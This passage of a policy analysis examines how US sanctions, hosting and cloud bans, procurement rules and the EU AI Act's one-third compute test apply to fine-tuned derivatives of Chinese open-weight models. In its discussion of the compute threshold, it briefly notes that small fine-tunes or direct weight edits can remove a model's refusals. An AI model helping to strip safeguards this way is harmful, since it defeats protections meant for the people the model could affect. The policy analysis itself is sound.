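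Advisories and liability have made less visible progress. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, has published critical evaluations of Chinese models. These partly serve as advisories, but they don't oblige anyone to stop using a model. Liability for hosts would probably need a new law and still appears to be a proposal.

The strongest American measure of the autumn was the November chip rule, which did not mention open weights. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five other countries. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as a way to stop Chinese AI companies from using American chips remotely. The Information's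 *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and American developers' measures against distillation as a joint threat to Chinese companies.

American policy is still unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power. Rhodium considers a policy between the two more likely.

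### What happens to a fine-tune when its maker is sanctioned

How these measures affect existing models depends on where they apply. Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese model under the Apache 2.0 licence, fine-tunes it to check medical insurance claims, and sells the result to hospitals and one federal agency. A year later, the US government sanctions the Chinese developer.

If the sanction is an Entity List entry, the American company can probably keep using the model. The list restricts what people may send to a listed developer, such as American chips, software or unpublished technical data, but doesn't forbid them to use what the developer has already published. The American company would have to take care if it shared private technical information with the developer, but its product would keep running and its Apache licence would remain valid.

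The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing may have made it harder for the company to train new models, but it didn't stop Americans from using its existing ones. Developers widely believe that Cognition built SWE-1.5, a coding model it launched in October 2025, on one of Zhipu's GLM models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used another GLM model to investigate the break-in to its systems.

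The Treasury Department has a stronger sanction, which freezes a company's American assets and forbids Americans from nearly all business with it. Our insurance software company owes the developer nothing, so it might again be able to keep using the model. But a company that pays for a commercial licence could no longer legally make the payments, and might then lose its permission to use the model. Alibaba's plan to charge its largest commercial users could expose them to this risk, which they would not face under an Apache licence.

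It is also uncertain whether a Treasury sanction could stop Americans from downloading free weights. The law behind most such sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020. Model weights are files of numbers that a computer runs to produce text, and a court might or might not treat them as informational materials.

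### Hosting sites and clouds

The US could instead order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the developer's models. The insurance software company would keep its own copy. Other users might notice sooner, because automated systems that download the model from Hugging Face would stop working until someone pointed them to a private copy or another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Removing derivatives would be much harder, because the Hub relies on uploaders' tags to identify them. An order covering all derivatives would affect honest uploaders first and reward those who leave out the tag. If hosts were also liable for mistakes, they might delete any model whose origin they couldn't prove, including many that aren't based on Chinese models. If the order covered only the developer's own pages, people could still get nearly identical quantised copies from other accounts.

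Cloud companies are easier to regulate because a few large businesses run most of the data centres that American companies rent, and they know who their customers are. A ban on running Chinese models in American clouds would most affect the largest models. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.5 takes up about 520 GB and needs at least seven 80 GB GPUs, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 4 GB and runs on a laptop.

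If the insurance software company used a small model, it could move its product to its own computers or install it at the hospitals. If it used a trillion-parameter model, it might have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on hardware or close the service. Cloud providers would also need to know what their customers were running. They can check the models they offer themselves, but they would have to inspect customers' data to check private files on rented machines, and many customers use open weights to avoid that kind of inspection.

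### Products and public buyers

The most direct way to restrict a derivative is to ban its sale. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, including China. It used this power in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The order banned new sales and, from late September, updates, but people who kept using the software faced no penalty under it.

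A similar order against a Chinese model would have less effect on existing users, because a language model's weights keep working without updates, whereas antivirus software soon becomes useless because it can't recognise new threats. The insurance software company would have to stop selling its product, but hospitals that had installed it could keep using it to check claims for years.

Such an order would also have to define a Chinese model, which can be difficult. Perplexity made the smaller version of R1 1776 from a DeepSeek model that was itself built on Meta's Llama. This version would count as American if the definition were based on the original weights, but as Chinese if it covered any model trained by a Chinese company at some stage. A definition that also covered models trained on data generated by Chinese models could include Nvidia's Bolt.

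A limit on the Chinese share of the computing used in training would produce different results again. If the limit were half, Composer 2 would pass because Moonshot contributed only about a quarter, even though all of Composer 2's weights derive from Kimi. The insurance company's product would probably fail, because most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the base model. Such a rule would favour large companies that can afford more training.

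Governments have the most control over what they buy themselves. An agency can ask a supplier to name its base model and teacher models, demand access to the weights and cancel the contract if the supplier lied. The insurance software company would lose its federal customer but could keep selling to hospitals. October's ban clearly covers DeepSeek's own app and API, but it is less obvious whether it covers an American product built on DeepSeek's weights. Agencies need an answer because the seller may know the product uses those weights when the buyer doesn't.

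If the company had to change its base model, it could reuse its insurance records and tests but would have to repeat the training, which might take weeks for a small fine-tune. Cursor would lose much more because it spent far more on its Chinese base model.

If Beijing instead prevented the developer from publishing its next model, the American product would remain as legal and useful as before. But the company would miss the upgrade and gradually fall behind competitors with newer base models.

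### Arguments over bans

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued against using Chinese models on security grounds, and CAISI's hijacking tests partly support his argument. Opponents can reply that this is a reason to test models from every country. A company can run open weights on an isolated machine and retrain them, neither of which is possible with a foreign API. But testing can miss flaws, so an agency with sensitive data may reasonably prefer a model from a supplier it trusts.

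A second argument for restrictions is economic. A ban would weaken the feedback loop Luong describes between the adoption and improvement of Chinese models, and give American open models a larger market. But the ban would apply only in the United States, so developers in India, Brazil or Germany could keep using Qwen. Experts quoted by Zhang in the state-run Global Times argue that American restrictions would raise costs and hurt innovation without curbing the global reach of Chinese models. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about other countries is sound.

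A ban on Chinese models has probably become less costly for American companies during 2026, because they can now choose large American open models such as Amazon's Ergo. It has also become less necessary, because companies that worry about Chinese models can now avoid them voluntarily. The Action Plan supports American alternatives, which gives companies another choice without forcing them to replace products that work.

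David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has cited Kimi K3's use in cyber defence as an argument against restrictions. OpenAI's access programme for approved security teams partly addresses that argument, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply, and a ban on Chinese weights would remove one of its alternatives.

Opponents also object that bans mainly affect people who obey the law. Criminals and foreign armed forces can keep using copies they have already downloaded, just as Meta's licence failed to stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama. This is a strong argument against using a ban to prevent misuse, but a weaker one against using it to keep Chinese models out of hospitals, banks and government offices, which follow the law. The insurance software company would comply with a product ban within weeks, and so would most of its competitors.

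In its 2024 report, NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights in general, and recommended that the government monitor their risks and prepare to act if necessary. The objection to this approach is that by the time the evidence is clear, the dangerous model may already be public. Nobody can recall a model once it is public, so a restriction meant to prevent misuse has to come before release.

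China's commerce ministry justifies its own controls by saying that AI able to create malicious code could help hostile groups attack critical infrastructure, and that the government should stop such technology from spreading. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, gave Global Times a more commercial reason, saying the catalogue would prevent other countries from "cherry-picking" China's advanced technology. The two aims can conflict, because a government trying to prevent misuse would hold back models with dangerous skills, but concern about competition might lead it to hold back the most useful ones. Foreign developers can't easily tell which reason is behind a delayed release.

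Controlling models before release also works only if other countries do something similar. If Beijing held back a Chinese model with strong hacking skills and an American company published an equally skilled one the next month, attackers would lose very little. In September 2026 the two governments set up a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use these to agree on which abilities no developer should publish, though neither country's current rules depend on such an agreement.

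## The EU AI Act: when a modifier becomes responsible

The European Union allows open-weight models and doesn't require a licence to publish them. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places legal duties on the provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market. For a derivative, the provider could be the maker of the base model or the company that modified it. The Act doesn't specify which, as the law firm Orrick pointed out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, a modifier normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Hardly any derivatives on the Hugging Face Hub come close to that threshold.

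### What a provider must do

These rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Even a model with only 600 million parameters exceeds this threshold if trained on 36 trillion tokens.

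Some models also count as having systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The table shows the duties of each kind of provider.

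| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

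Open-source developers get exemptions because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, because the weights reveal little about either. If their model has systemic risk, they lose all the exemptions. The cybersecurity duty that then applies makes less sense for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone can already download the weights.

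Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to make it open source under the guidelines. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences should qualify, but licences that require large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does, don't. Charging for use above a certain scale also counts as monetisation, so Alibaba would probably lose the exemptions for any model whose largest commercial users have to pay. Developers may still forbid specific dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

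### The one-third test

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for an original model with systemic risk. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

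A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also meet the safety duties in the last row of the table.

The test appears to have stayed the same since July 2025. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). In April 2026, a Commission FAQ repeated the one-third test and both fallback figures. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no change to the main duties of model providers.

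### A worked example

The guidelines use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has roughly 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold for a modifier to become a provider is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on 1 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, around 6,000 times less than the threshold.

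The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. To exceed the threshold, a company would have to train the model on a third as many tokens as its original developer did, or 6 trillion. Even under the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, it would need about 174 billion tokens.

The next table applies the test to three real derivatives. The first two came out before the rules applied, so they are only illustrations.

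| Derivative | Operations added | Line | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 examples | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.001% |
| Mistral 7B, trained further on 100 billion Japanese tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²² (fallback) | 13% |
| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | about 900% |

The s1 figure assumes that the GPUs ran at half their maximum speed, as in the guidelines' examples. The Composer 2 figure is based on estimates by Cursor and Epoch AI. It may include the operations Composer 2 used to write its practice attempts, which may not count towards the one-third threshold under the guidelines. But generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on it, so Cursor would probably be well above the threshold even without them.

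If these estimates are right and Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor is its provider. The guidelines also count the computing used to train the original weights. This would bring Composer 2's total to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk. Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, is below the threshold. Cursor, an American company, could therefore have safety duties that Kimi K2.5's Chinese developer doesn't.

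### How many derivatives the rule reaches

Nobody has counted the derivatives modified enough to make the modifier responsible under the Act, but they are probably fewer than one in a thousand. In Hugging Face's breakdown of Qwen derivatives, 77% were adapters or quantised copies, which need little or no training. Most full fine-tunes use a tiny fraction of the tokens used in the original training.

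Few organisations carry out training runs large enough to make them responsible for a model they modify. If the original is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²³ operations, the modification must use at least 3.3 × 10²². The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and possibly another 126. That number will have grown since, but it is small compared with the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone on the Hub.

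The European Commission intended the rule to reach few modifiers, and its *General FAQ* says that they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Those few may matter out of proportion to their number, because a company that spends enough on training to become a provider usually has a product with many users.

### Why the Commission measures computing

The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply without hiring an evaluator. Most modifiers know how many tokens they trained on or how long they used their GPUs, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%. The Commission also expects modifications above the threshold to use a lot of new data, which makes a copyright policy and a data summary worth having. It set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute, rather than a fixed amount, to treat large and small models alike.

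The main objection to the compute threshold is that small modifications can greatly change a model's risks. A little fine-tuning or a direct edit to the weights can remove refusals, and the s1 researchers nearly doubled a model's mathematics score with 0.001% of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Conversely, a company could train a model on trillions of tokens of harmless text and become a provider without making the model any more dangerous.

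The risk a model poses can change even when nobody modifies that model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the first program more accurate could make the alarm less reliable.

The guidelines call computing an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. They also treat the one-third figure as an indication, so the Commission could hold a company responsible for a smaller but dangerous modification. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. So companies can't rely completely on the figure, especially since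 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the General FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test, so a company just below it would have good reason to think it won't be held responsible.

The Commission's reasoning also implies that the original developer should deal with smaller modifications. The Commission makes those who modify a model substantially responsible partly because the original developer couldn't have foreseen how their changes would affect the systemic risk. But a developer can foresee that someone will fine-tune its model to remove refusals, so by the same logic it should test for that before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

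This works only for models with systemic risk, because developers of other models have no duty to assess risks. The 32-billion-parameter model in the example was trained with well under 10²⁵ operations, so its developer can publish it under an Apache licence without any safety testing. Someone else can then remove its refusals without becoming a provider. Under the model rules, neither of them has to check whether the modified model is dangerous.

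A test based on results would catch more of these cases. The Commission says it may use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose, and it could do the same for modifications. But then hundreds of thousands of uploaders might have to test their models, most of which have hardly any users, to find out whether the rules applied to them. A narrower rule, covering only modifications meant to remove safeguards, would be much less of a burden, though regulators would still struggle to find anonymous uploaders.

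### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

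The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers are most useful for closed derivatives such as Composer 2, which outsiders otherwise can't examine. Evaluators can already download an open-weight model, and a withdrawal order would leave existing copies in use. For open models, the power to demand documents about training data is probably more useful.

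The Commission's AI Office has so far preferred technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fail, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Since 31 July, companies that build on a model have been able to complain to the Commission about the model's provider.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and the first Qwen3 models, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions as the same model if the same developer builds them from the original training run, so some new releases may also qualify for the delay. But anyone else who now makes significant changes to one of these older models probably has to comply immediately, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025).

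### Derivatives in high-risk products

A company far below the one-third line can still have extensive duties because of how it uses a derivative. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. It is the provider of a high-risk system, though not of a general-purpose model. In a similar example, Schnurr's recruiting company has duties because it uses the model for a new purpose, even though it doesn't retrain it.

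The company must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the system. Before selling the tool, it must show the system meets the requirements and register it in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

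Schnurr considers it unclear whether an employer becomes a provider if its staff use a general chatbot to compare candidates but rank them by hand.

The company will also need information about its base model. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, it must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical help they will provide. The article exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Alibaba could hardly sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its Qwen models, and the article doesn't specify how this should work for a public release. In practice, the company may have to find the model's weaknesses itself, which is easier with access to the weights than with a closed model.

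### Makers with no European office

A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris if it puts a model on the EU market, which includes uploading it to a public site that Europeans can use. Hosting the model doesn't make Hugging Face its provider. Developers based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 54 allows regulators to deal with the representative instead of the developer. A representative who has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

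Open-source developers don't need a representative in the EU unless their model has systemic risk. If a Chinese company publishes a smaller model under an Apache licence, it remains the provider and still owes a copyright policy and a data summary, but regulators may have nobody in Europe to ask for them. They could fine the company, though they might struggle to collect if it had no European assets. A European business that builds on the model is responsible for its own product, but not for documents the developer failed to provide.

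But if the developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, a company that puts the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't retrained the model. As the provider, it might have to summarise the model's training data without ever having seen it.
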